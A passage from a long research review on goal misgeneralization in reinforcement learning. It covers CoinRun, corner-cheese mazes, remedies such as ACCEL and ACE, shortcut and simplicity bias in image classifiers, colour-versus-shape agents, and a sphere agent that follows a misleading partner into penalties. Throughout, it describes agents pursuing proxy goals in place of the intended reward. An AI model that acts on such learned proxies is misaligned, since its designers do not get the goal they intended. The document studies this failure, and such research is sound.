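In the corner maze, every version produced agents that pursued the cheese when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, whereas ordinary training failed at that share. ACCEL with exact regret did best and was robust in all three games at every share above zero, even 0.001%. At that share, ordinary training of the same length would have included about 16 distinguishing levels in the cheese games. Runs with these methods took roughly twice as long as ordinary training, because the program also had to play levels to assess their regret.

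The other versions all failed when the share of distinguishing levels was too low. If these levels are rare enough, the program seldom samples one, and if there are none, it has nothing to store or copy. In the main experiments, edits to a corner level never moved the cheese. When the researchers allowed edits that moved it, ACCEL prevented the failure even with no distinguishing levels in the original mix. But to allow such edits, a designer has to treat the cheese's position as something that can vary, which the corner maze's designers had deliberately not done.

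In the keys and chests environment, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. Suppose an agent could open three chests in a level but has never opened more than one, because it spends its time on keys. Its best return so far and its current return are both about 1, so the estimated regret is near zero when the true regret is close to 2. The program then discards the levels that the agent most needs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute the poor result to this kind of bias, since high returns are hard to reach by chance when chests are scarce.

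The researchers took one agent from each corner-maze setting and tested it on 122 copies of a single maze that differed only in where the cheese was. More advanced methods and larger shares of distinguishing data generally produced agents that found the cheese in more places, but even some successful agents failed when it was in particular spots.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also varied how far from the corner the cheese could be in the distinguishing levels. Ordinary training did badly whether the cheese was kept near the corner or could be anywhere. The regret-based methods sometimes produced agents that found cheese throughout the maze after training only with cheese near the corner. Narrow variation can therefore be enough to teach the intended goal, provided the agent gets a lot of practice with it.

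### Two candidate rewards and one bit of help

The remedies so far depend on rewarding the agent in distinguishing levels. Armstrong and colleagues tried to avoid such rewards in CoinRun. Their method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), starts with an agent trained only on levels with the coin at the end. The agent then explores 50 test levels with displaced coins, where it receives no reward information. It mostly moves right and saves images from the first 50 steps.

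The algorithm compares these images with rewarded and unrewarded ones from training, and constructs two candidate reward functions that both fit the training data. In the experiment, one candidate rewarded reaching the right-hand end and the other rewarded getting the coin. A person can look at a typical high-scoring image for each candidate and pick the right one, which supplies one bit of information. The agent then trains in test levels for 100,000 steps, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

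| Agent | Displaced coins collected |
|---|---|
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE without the human choice | 65.42% |
| ACE with the human choice | 71.70% |

When no human chose between the two candidate rewards, the agent pursued their average and still achieved half of the full method's improvement over the standard agent. Behaviour in individual levels also suggests a change of goal. In the level where the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall, the ACE agent turned back and took the coin.

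The percentages don't show how much of the gain came from the new goal, because the ACE agent also had extra practice in levels with displaced coins. A useful control would have been an agent given the same practice but rewarded for moving right. The full method still missed 28% of the coins.

A person can easily choose between two candidate goals, or pick from eight with three yes-or-no answers, but only if ACE has proposed the intended one. The algorithm is proprietary and its developers ran the test themselves, so outsiders cannot readily check how it arrived at "coin" and "right" when "wall" also fitted the training levels. ACE also still needs images from distinguishing levels, where the coin is away from the end, though nobody has to attach rewards to them.

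### Which part of the charge this answers

In the corner maze with 1% distinguishing levels, agents still learned to go to the corner, even though doing so earned no reward in thousands of levels. A lack of evidence against the proxy, which was the sceptic's objection to CoinRun, therefore cannot explain this result. A learner that applied Bayes' rule would have rejected the hypothesis that reaching the corner earns a reward after one unrewarded visit. Ordinary training only raises the average reward, and a policy that fails in 1% of levels can still have a very high average.

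The CoinRun results give more support to the sceptic, who is largely right that changing the training levels would prevent the failure in that game. This best-known example of goal misgeneralization depends heavily on levels that almost never separate the goals, and moving the coin in one level out of fifty would have made the failure much less common.

The experimenters also chose the shares of distinguishing levels, so these results, like the earlier ones, don't measure how often the failure occurs in practice. They do show that an estimate of that frequency should not count only features that never vary in training, because a feature that breaks the correlation once in a hundred cases can also be dangerous.

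Nobody can yet predict the necessary share from a description of the task. Brown and Young study the broader problem of predicting an agent's behaviour in new environments from its training, and they tested each of their training procedures in more than 250 such environments. They note that researchers know comparatively little about how a sequence of training stages affects an agent's final behaviour. In the ordinary training that Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied, the distinguishing levels were spread evenly through the run. The same number of levels might have a different effect if the agent met them all at the beginning, or only after it had learned to head for the corner.

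## Which feature is learned when two predict the reward equally well

To call the CoinRun result a bias of the learner, we would want someone to predict the preference before training, from a measurement that doesn't use the test levels. We would also want the preference to persist when incidental details change, such as object size or the random seed.

Most of the relevant evidence comes from image classification, where a network learns to label pictures. An experimenter can make several features predict the label during training, then test the network on images where those features appear in every combination. Researchers use "cue" for a feature that helps identify the label and "shortcut" for a cue that works in training but fails elsewhere.

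### Four candidate explanations

One explanation is simplicity. Of all the functions that fit the training data, the network tends to learn one with a short description. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, base their version on a result about networks with randomly chosen weights. The probability that such a network computes a function $f$ is roughly limited by

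$$p(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where $K(f)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $f$, the length of the shortest program that computes it, and $a > 0$ and $b$ are constants that don't depend on $f$. Each additional $1/a$ bits of complexity halves the limit. But this is only an upper limit, and it describes random weights, so it takes a further argument to show that trained networks follow the same pattern.

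A second explanation is that when two features are equally predictive, the network relies on the one it can extract more easily from the input. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls this ease of extraction a feature's availability and distinguishes it from predictivity, which is how reliably the feature indicates the label.

The third explanation is about order. Whichever feature the network learns first removes most of the pressure to learn the other. Classifiers usually minimize a loss that, with two labels, equals $\log(1+e^{-m})$ for each example, where $m$ measures how strongly the network favours the correct label. The example's influence on the next change to the weights is proportional to

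$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

At the start, $m$ is about 0 and this value is 0.5. Once an easy feature has raised $m$ to 5, it is about 0.007, or about 75 times smaller. A second feature in the same examples then gets very little training, however well it predicts the label. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reviews several studies in which networks learned simple functions before complex ones, so the feature learned first may often be the simpler one.

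The last explanation is that networks learn to use an object's location more easily than its identity. It fits the results from CoinRun and the corner maze, but it was meant to explain those results.

### Colour first, orientation last

Scimeca and colleagues built training sets in which several cues always varied together. In a set with three labels, for example, every image labelled 1 might share one colour, one shape and one size, and each other label would have its own colour, shape and size. A network could label every training image correctly by using any one cue. The test images combined cues from different labels. If small size went with label 1, triangles with label 2 and blue with label 3, the network's answer for a small blue triangle would show which cue it used.

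The researchers scored each network by how often its answers matched each cue across all the combinations. A network that used only colour would score 100% for colour and 33.3% for every other cue, because a third of the combinations match by chance. They trained a plain feedforward network, a convolutional network called ResNet20 and a Vision Transformer, each from ten random starting points. On simple drawings, all three relied mainly on colour, with scores near 100%. ResNet20 also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers removed colour from the tied cues, scale became the dominant cue.

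The ranking holds across ten starting points and three types of network, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Scimeca and colleagues also measured each cue's complexity by finding the smallest version of ResNet20 that could learn that cue alone with less than 1% error on the training images. As a second measure, they took networks that already used a given cue, disturbed their weights and retrained them on the tied images. The further the weights could move before the network stopped using the cue, the larger that cue's "basin".

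| Cue | Parameters needed | Rank in ResNet20's preference | Rank in basin size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Scale | 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | More than 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

The complexity ranking matches the preferences exactly, while the basin ranking swaps scale and shape. Because the researchers measured complexity with a network of the same type, "simple" here means "easy for a small ResNet". That measure is good enough for forecasting, but it doesn't show that description length causes the preferences. A network can read an object's colour from a single pixel but needs many pixels to recognize its shape, so colour is arguably both the simpler and the more available cue.

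The experiment is less informative about photographs of faces. There, networks relied most on ethnicity, then on gender and age, but none of these cues accounted for their perfect accuracy on the tied images. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks used another, unlabelled cue. The experiment also doesn't test the position explanation, because the position of objects in the drawings varied at random and never competed with colour or shape.

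### Simple features against more reliable ones

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Harshay Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020; not the Shah and colleagues who built the monster game) defines simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that separates the labels as well as possible. If all the positive examples lie on one side of a point and the negative examples on the other, the boundary needs only one piece. If the two labels alternate in five bands along a line, which the researchers call a 5-slab feature, it needs four.

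Researchers trained networks on data with one single-cut feature and many 5-slab features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features a network used, they shuffled some features' values among the test examples. Shuffling the single-cut feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the others made no difference, even when there were 249 of them. Networks trained without the single-cut feature reached 100% accuracy, so they were able to learn the 5-slab features.

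The same thing happened with images that had a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could classify the vehicles with 95.4% accuracy when trained on vehicles alone. Harshay Shah and colleagues also made the simple feature less reliable, so that it gave the right label only 95% of the time, and combined it with 7-slab features that were always right. The networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data. Combining several independently trained networks didn't remove the preference, because they all relied on the same feature.

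In a similar test, *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) gave a network 32 binary digits. Half of them contained an easy feature, which the network could compute as a weighted sum. The other half contained a hard feature, which depended on how digits combined, so no single digit was informative. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the network relied more on the easy one even when that matched only 80% of the time. The network trained on only 256 examples, so more data might have changed how much it relied on each feature.

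Hermann and Lampinen also found an easy way to forecast a network's preference between features. They made pictures with ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, then trained networks on versions in which two of these features were perfectly correlated. After training, they tested how well a simple linear classifier could recover each feature from the network's internal activity. In these pairs, colour was easier to recover than shape, and shape was easier to recover than texture. They found the same order in untrained networks with random weights, so one could have ranked the features before training. However, the test shows which information a network retained, and the network may not have based its answers on all of it.

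In CoinRun, it is hard to say what would count as a simple feature. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because there was no general, rigorous definition of a feature. Nobody knows how many straight pieces a boundary would need to separate the screens on which a player seeking the coin should jump from those on which it should not.

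### A larger object can beat a more reliable one

Hermann and colleagues adjusted availability independently. In one experiment, each picture contained a circle and a square, and each object's colour indicated the label with 90% reliability. A convolutional network, ResNet-18, relied more on whichever object was larger. When the larger object was four times as available, the network relied more on it even if its colour was less reliable.

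Their mathematical analysis gives an approximate rate of exchange. Let $a_i$ be the scale of feature $i$ in the input, and let $\mu_i$ be the distance of each label's average from the dividing point, in standard deviations. The feature's predictivity is then

$$\rho_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\operatorname{erf}\left(\mu_i/\sqrt{2}\right)\right)$$

The output of a wide two-layer ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product $a_i\mu_i$, where $a_i$ is the feature's scale and $\mu_i$ increases with its predictivity. Predictivity of 90% corresponds to $\mu \approx 1.28$, and 85% to $\mu \approx 1.04$, so the output would be more sensitive to the less predictive feature if that feature's scale were more than about 24% larger. If both features are equally predictive, the output is always more sensitive to the one with the larger scale.

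The analysis depends on several approximations and establishes the direction of the bias better than its size. The difference in sensitivity first appears in the ninth derivative of the measure the researchers use. Their theory predicts no such bias in a linear network, and in their experiments linear networks had very little, while deeper networks had more. The researchers gave linear and nonlinear networks the same data, so this difference is evidence that the feature learned depends partly on the network.

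Background scenery had a similar effect in photographs of birds, where the network relied on it more than its predictive value justified. The network became better at recognizing birds in unfamiliar surroundings when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or removed the background's colour.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that, on its measure, a shortcut's availability rose with its correlation with the true label, so the measure doesn't fully separate availability from predictivity. The measure could also miss a shortcut that the network learned later than another one, which suggests that availability is harder to measure when several shortcuts compete. This could matter in CoinRun, which has at least two shortcuts, "move right" and "go to the wall".

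### A preference for texture that depended on the test

The best-known claim of this kind is that convolutional networks prefer texture to shape. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested them on hybrid pictures, such as one with the outline of a boat and the texture of a chair. The networks mostly labelled these pictures by texture, while people mostly labelled them by shape. But networks retained shape better than texture on Hermann and Lampinen's tied drawings, which is a reason to doubt that the preference holds for every kind of picture.

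Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, identify three problems with the hybrid pictures and how people responded to them. The texture often included colour and small pieces of outline. It covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more of the picture than the shape cue did. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

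The second problem is availability. Hermann and colleagues describe an experiment in which Tartaglini and colleagues faded the background texture in such pictures. As the texture faded, networks increasingly classified by shape. At least part of the apparent preference for texture therefore came from how much of the picture the testers had filled with it.

Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut pictures into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt shape, using a coarse grid for the overall outline and a finer one for local shape. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained.

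| Viewer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| CLIP, trained on images with text | 96% | 76% | 95% |

The ResNet50 with basic training depended much more on local shape than on texture, and a modern training procedure greatly reduced this dependence. Networks trained to classify medical images depended more on colour, and those trained to classify aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias.

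Their own test has a weakness too, because it didn't suppress the cues equally. In a check with nearly the same settings, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture on their combined measure, while the finer shuffling left only about 18% of the shape. Some of the difference between 80% and 28% may come from removing more shape than texture. They acknowledge that suppression is never complete and that shuffling creates artificial blocks.

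The two tests also measure different things, because a network may need local shape to recognize an ordinary photograph and still follow texture when the two conflict. The CoinRun experiments include both kinds of test, since moving the coin puts two cues in conflict and making it invisible suppresses one. The evidence no longer supports the claim that convolutional networks have a fixed preference for texture, but a network trained on ImageNet may well follow texture when cues conflict in a particular way.

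### A maze network that follows both cheese and corner

In the image experiments, one cue often became almost completely dominant, but a trained agent's goals may depend on more than one cue. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of the 15 networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese in corner regions of different sizes. In this network's training mazes, the cheese could be on any free square within the five-by-five region at the upper right, so it was not always in the corner itself.

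The researchers studied about 5,000 mazes in which the cheese was outside that region and the path to the cheese separated from the path to the corner at some point. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

The agent's choices also depended on the layout. Always predicting that it would reach the cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time, while a statistical model using three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The distances were from the cheese to the corner, from the cheese to the fork in steps, and from the cheese to the fork in a straight line. The straight-line distance helped predict the agent's choice even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. It doesn't affect how long the walk takes, so visual closeness to the cheese seems to have influenced the agent in its own right.

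Mini and colleagues then looked inside the network and found, about halfway through it, 11 channels out of 128 whose activity followed the cheese's location. A channel is a grid of numbers laid out roughly like the maze. They replaced the activity in these 11 channels with activity from a different maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. These channels therefore affect the agent's moves mainly, though not only, through the location of the cheese.

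In another test, the researchers set just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network to a high positive value. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the route to the upper right corner. Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more effectively than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also respond to the cheese.

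The researchers could also adjust the agent's attraction to the cheese and to the corner separately. They recorded the difference in the network's activity with and without cheese, and subtracting this difference made the agent less likely to go for the cheese. Adding a similar difference for the corner made the agent more likely to go there, and the two adjustments worked when combined. But adding the cheese difference did not increase cheese-seeking, and subtracting the corner difference did not reduce corner-seeking, so the adjustments do not simply control the strength of two goals.

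Mini and colleagues describe the network as having several context-dependent goals. A cautious reading is that the cheese and the corner both influence its moves, and the layout affects which has more influence. The five-by-five region may have encouraged this mixture, because the training rewards gave the agent a reason to look for cheese near the corner. The researchers found mostly similar statistical patterns in more than a dozen networks trained with other regions, so the mixture is probably not specific to this network. The network may therefore not have learned a single goal, and a good forecast would have to give the probability of each choice for each layout.

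### Could anyone have predicted the CoinRun result?

Writers have mostly applied these explanations to CoinRun after seeing the result. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, an online discussion of the published experiments, asks whether the outcome was predictable and suggests that agents learn the simplest goal that works. Like the defenders of counting, it argues that more combinations of weights produce a simple goal than a complex one. To measure this, it proposes disturbing trained networks and retraining them, much as Scimeca and colleagues had already done with images. A commenter suggests looking instead at the order in which agents learn things.

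The discussion compares "pick up the coin and go to the end" with "go to the end". The second must be simpler, because it is part of the first. But the reward only required the agent to get the coin, and it is much less obvious that "get the coin" is more complex than "go to the end".

The four explanations would have suggested different things about CoinRun.

| Explanation | What one could measure beforehand | Likely forecast |
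|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | The smallest network that can learn each goal alone | "Move right" for the actor, no clear forecast for the critic |
| Availability | The size and contrast of each object on the screen | The wall rather than the coin |
| Order of learning | How soon agents learn each goal alone | "Move right" |
| Position before identity | How well agents learn places and objects in other games | The end rather than the coin |

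Availability explains the critic better than the actor. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible, and the tall wall there covers more of the screen than a coin. But the actor ran through the wall when it could, and "move right" is not an object on the screen. Applied directly, the preference for colour in the image experiments would have been a poor guide, because it might have suggested that a distinctively coloured coin would be easy to learn.

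The most plausible explanation for the actor's behavior is that it learns to move right first. The screen scrolls, so in a long level the coin is out of view for much of the run, while moving right is useful from the first steps. By the time the coin appears, an agent that keeps going right will reach it anyway. Once the agent collects nearly every coin this way, its predictions of reward are accurate and training has little error left to correct. This explanation also fits the improvement from placing the coin at random in 2% of levels, because always moving right would then keep producing errors. But nobody has shown that CoinRun agents learn in this order. Researchers could test this by saving copies of an agent throughout training, then running each copy in levels with displaced coins to see whether the agent ever pursued the coin before it settled on moving right.

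The agent that Mini and colleagues studied complicates the position explanation, because it usually went to the cheese even when the cheese was outside the region it had always occupied during training.

Someone who knew the image experiments in 2021 could reasonably have guessed that the agent would rely on whichever feature was easiest to learn, and that agents trained from different seeds would mostly learn the same one. But none of these studies measured which feature was easiest to learn in CoinRun. A fair test would train some agents on levels where only the coin earns reward, wherever it is, and others on levels where only reaching the end does. The experimenters would record how quickly each group learned, then publish a forecast of which goal a third group would learn on levels where the coin is always at the end. They could repeat the comparison with a larger coin or a shorter wall,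 which should change the outcome if it depends on how easy each feature is to detect, but not if the agent has only learned to press "right".

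## Colour against shape: a preference traced to pixels and seeds

In CoinRun and the corner maze, an agent could follow a location instead of an object. To test an agent that couldn't rely on location, Langosco and colleagues also trained one in mazes where the goal, a yellow line, lay in a random square. At test they replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red line, again in random squares. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting levels where it had to cross one object to reach the other. The sampling error is about 6 points either way, so this agent clearly favoured the gem. As the researchers noted, this preference is a failure only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines.

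Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had described a similar test with other objects. An agent trained to reach a yellow gem consistently chose a yellow star over a red gem. Both tests seem to show that the agents generalize by colour, as image classifiers often do when colour and shape predict the label equally well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to test this explanation.

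### Objects that vanished from the agent's view

Ramanauskas and Şimşek began by running the original code, and their agents also went reliably to the yellow gem. They then looked at the images the network receives. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, and the program shrinks this to 64 by 64 for the agent. The largest mazes have 25 squares on each side, so each square is only two or three pixels wide after shrinking. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. When they were visible, each object was one to four coloured pixels.

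This could produce a lean towards the gem without any preference for yellow. Suppose an agent goes to whichever object it can see, and picks at random when it sees both or neither. It will choose the gem in a share of levels equal to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.8-0.5) = 65\%$$

where 0.8 and 0.5 are the shares of levels in which the gem and the line are visible. An agent that always takes the gem when it sees both would score between 80% and 90%, depending on how often the two objects vanish together. The reported 89% is at the top of that range and far above 65%, so the original agent probably did prefer the yellow gem to the red line when it could see them.

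The shrinking may have affected training too. An agent that often can't see its goal needs some way to search, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest it may have learned a routine, such as following the left wall, that would lead it to some objects by accident. The drawings also had smaller flaws. The yellow gem and the yellow line were slightly different shades, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

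### A smaller maze and a hundred agents

To remove these problems, Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the line and the gem in pure colours and fixed the maze at five by five squares, which made the shapes visible to the agent. They also removed dead ends, so that neither object could block the only route to the other. Training an agent now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. The first agent they trained on the yellow line preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original result.

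They then trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seeds, and tested each on the same 1,000 new levels. They measured skill by the average number of steps taken to reach an object, which was about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random. They measured preference by which object the agent touched first.

An agent can touch an object by accident, so they also needed a baseline. They put a yellow line and an invisible object in the maze, and the agent stepped on the invisible one about 20% of the time on its way to the line. A score of 80% therefore counts as a complete preference. If an agent heads for the gem in a share $p$ of levels and for the line in the rest, its expected score for the gem is

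$$0.8\,p + 0.2\,(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.6\,p$$

An agent that scores 65%, for example, is heading for the gem in about three quarters of the levels.

In the original comparison between a red line and a yellow gem, most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the gem and a few had no preference. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek made the line green, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still went to the gem. Most of them remained skilful, but when the line was blue, some agents lost much of their skill. A general preference for colour over shape doesn't explain these differences, since the red, green and blue lines all match the training goal in shape but not in colour.

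### What yellow looks like to a network

Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how a computer stores colour. The agent receives every image as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue light. Yellow is red and green together, with no blue. Against a black background, the objects look like this in the three channels.

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
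|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training goal) | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible | Invisible |
| Blue line | Invisible | Invisible | Visible |

An agent can find the yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both, and it earns the same reward in each case. When the choice is between a green line and a yellow gem, an agent that has learned to use only the green channel sees both, and the green line looks exactly like the line from training. An agent that uses only the red channel sees just the gem. The first agent will appear to prefer shape and the second colour, although they may differ only in which channel they use.

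Shape can still affect the agent's choice. In the green channel, the gem is as bright as the line, so an agent that consistently picks the line there must be responding to its shape or to something correlated with shape, such as the number of bright pixels.

If this account is right, the red and green lines should have produced similar results, but they didn't. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected the maze's background textures. The colours in these textures are unevenly spread over the three channels, so an object can stand out more in one channel than in another. When they trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, the two lines gave much more similar results. On grey backgrounds the difference disappeared, although the agents lost more of their skill at test.

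The researchers also had the agents choose between a red line and a green line on black backgrounds. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests they had learned to use both channels. Which colour an agent favoured depended only on the random seed. In CoinRun, the invisible-coin test had made such an even split unlikely.

Agreement between seeds on one test is evidence of a systematic cause for that behaviour, but the agents may still have learned different things. Langosco and colleagues had reported consistent results across seeds, and most of the 100 agents in the smaller maze also agreed in the red-line test. However, agents that agreed there behaved differently from one another when the line was green.

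### What the channels leave unexplained

If the channels explain the apparent preference for colour, an agent that relies on green should choose the yellow gem over the red line, because the red line is invisible in the green channel. An agent that relies on red sees both objects and should choose the line, because its shape is familiar. Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked this by predicting each agent's choice between the gem and the red line from its choice between the green and red lines. The prediction accounted for 56% of the variation between agents ($R^2 = 0.56$).

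The relationship is strong for such a simple measure, but weaker than they had expected. Noise in the tests explains little of the remaining 44%, because with 1,000 levels the sampling error on a single agent's score is at most about 1.6 points. Some of it may come from fitting a straight line to preferences that bunch at the extremes. But some agents went against the prediction. Agent 8894, named for its seed, preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem. It seems to have learned both the shape and a colour, and given the shape more weight.

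Another experiment gave more direct evidence against the channel account. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. Only one channel shows that line, so they expected no misgeneralization. But the agents split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, which the researchers say they can't explain. The green in the yellow line may have led some agents to avoid it. The same agents chose a red line over a green one more than 80% of the time, above the score for a complete preference, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agents may have mistaken green and blue lines for walls.

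The average scores could also hide choices that depend on the level. Dorn et al., in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, report that agents in another simple environment generally pursued a mixture of goals, and that their choice was "often inexplicable". They propose that subtle features of the environment determine which goal an agent pursues. An agent that takes the gem in half of its levels might be indifferent or might be responding to such a feature.

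### One agent in 512

Ramanauskas and Şimşek had noticed isolated points in many of their plots. To look for rare behaviour, they trained another 512 agents. The goal was now a white line on a black background. The line is visible in all three colour channels, so an agent has more ways to find it. They tested every agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels for each pair.

Of the 512 agents, only agent 439 was highly skilful and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Two other agents treated white and yellow lines alike, apparently because they ignored the blue channel. Agent 2505 had no colour preference and did well in every test. Agent 2875 did worse than random movement whenever both lines were red, green or blue.

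The researchers used several statistical tools and sorted the results in many ways to look for unusual agents, so they were bound to find some. They dismiss one find, a circular preference among three colours, as almost certainly chance. Agent 439's preference is too strong to be chance, but a single case is weak evidence of how common such agents are. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 90.

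If 1 in 512 agents is an exception to the usual preference, an experiment with ten seeds has only about a 2% chance of including one. Ten seeds can show what a learner usually does, but they will nearly always miss an exception this rare.

### A bias without a fixed direction

Sceptics who blame the experimenter can find much support in these results. Langosco and colleagues happened to use a red line. If they had used a green one, agents trained from different seeds might have differed in their preferences, and nobody would have concluded that they prefer colour. The result also depended on the textures, the image size and the line's thickness, and nobody appears to have chosen any of these with this test in mind.

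This criticism differs from that of the corner maze, where the experimenters knew exactly which correlation they had created. Here they linked yellow to the line shape, but because of the image format, this linked at least three cues: the shape, red-channel brightness and green-channel brightness. The experimenters' division into "colour or shape" didn't match the inputs from which the network learned.

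The rendering only made the channels available, and nothing in the reward prevented an agent from using red and green equally. Many agents showed no strong preference. Others settled firmly on one channel, which is a kind of bias because the training data didn't require it. They may have done so because a network that has found one sufficient cue has little error left from which to learn another. Ramanauskas and Şimşek call the choice of channel arbitrary. One could predict that a group of such agents would split, but not which channel a particular agent would favour from the training levels alone.

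How far these results apply to the original mazes is uncertain, because all the 100-agent comparisons used the smaller maze. Repeating a single comparison at the original size would have taken about 4,000 hours of processor time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also warn that their maze may be too uniform for agents to learn any meaningful generalization. They expect agents given more complex visual tasks to show a real preference between colour and shape, even if the maze agents did not.

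### Colour and shape in other worlds

*Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (Hill, Clark and colleagues, 2017) had already tested this in a richer setting, with agents trained to move through a simulated 3D room in first person. The agent received a word, such as "pencil" or "blue", and earned a reward for bumping into whichever of two rotating objects matched it. A few invented words were ambiguous. "Dax", for example, always meant a black pencil, and the agent saw neither black objects nor pencils in any other context. In the test, the agent chose between a blue pencil and a black fork.

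The agents' choices depended on the other words they had learned.

| Other words in training | Preference for the ambiguous word |
|---|---|
| 8 colours, no shapes | Colour, strongly |
| 8 colours, 8 shapes | Colour |
| 20 shapes, no colours | Shape |

Hill and colleagues suggest that the network preferred colour in the balanced case because it can read colour directly from the pixels, whereas it has to compute shape. But training on shape words alone reversed the preference, so the network's design did not determine it. The paper's curves average the best five of 16 training runs, which also differed in their settings, so they show little about the effect of the seed.

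Brown and Young's maze agents generally carried over shape more than colour, but the preference also depended on which shapes and colours the experimenter used. An agent trained on a red cross mostly sought other crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mostly sought other red objects. Brown and Young summarized such effects by fitting a model that gives each feature a strength, roughly how much training on that feature raises an agent's attraction to other objects that have it.

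| Feature | Fitted strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
| Plus | 6.1 |
| Blue | 4.8 |
| Red | 4.5 |
| Diamond | 3.5 |
| Black | 1.6 |

Three of the four training shapes are stronger than any colour, but the diamond is weaker than red or blue. An experimenter who used only diamonds could have reported a preference for colour. Black is weakest, which is another effect of how the designers drew the maze. The walls are also black, so an agent that sought black things would have been drawn to them.

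The order of training also matters. When Brown and Young trained an agent on a red diamond and then on a red cross, its preference for red grew stronger, and it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. They attribute the general preference for shape over colour to their convolutional network, but Hill and colleagues also used one and found a preference for colour in their balanced case. Shape may be harder to learn from rotating objects than from flat symbols. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, so a single agent's preference, such as the red-diamond agent's for red, might change if they trained it again.

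## Correlations that no experimenter planted

Nearly all the mazes, drawings and platform levels described so far came from people studying how networks learn and generalize. The objection that these researchers build in the failure would be weaker if it also appeared in systems made for other purposes. Shah and colleagues describe two cases as found "in the wild", and they add several image classifiers from earlier work. The origin of the correlation matters in each case. Somebody planted at least one of these correlations on purpose, and an even more famous example of the same kind probably never happened.

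### An agent that follows its partner into penalties

The stronger of the two cases is the agent that visits coloured spheres, from a separate project on cultural transmission (learning a behaviour by watching others). The program sets a random order for the spheres at the start of each episode. The agent gains reward for entering the correct next sphere and loses reward for entering a wrong one. During training, a scripted bot sometimes accompanies the agent and visits the spheres in the right order, though it may disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order once the bot had gone.

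Shah and colleagues then paired the agent with an "anti-expert", a bot that always goes to a wrong sphere next, and kept this bot in the world for the whole episode. The agent followed it from penalty to penalty and scored far worse than a random policy. The agent's observations included its past reward, so it had the information it needed to notice that something was wrong. Shah and colleagues tested each kind of partner with 100 random seeds and selected the published videos of this agent at random.

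The agent had probably never needed that information while following a partner. An agent exploring alone will sometimes enter a wrong sphere and be penalized, but in training the partner was always right. "Visit the correct spheres" and "follow the partner if there is one" therefore earned much the same reward.

The reward was not the only thing that shaped this agent. Its designers also used an auxiliary loss, an extra training target, which asked the network to predict the partner's position relative to the agent. Training then lowers a sum of roughly this form:

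$$L = L_{\text{reward}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{partner}}$$

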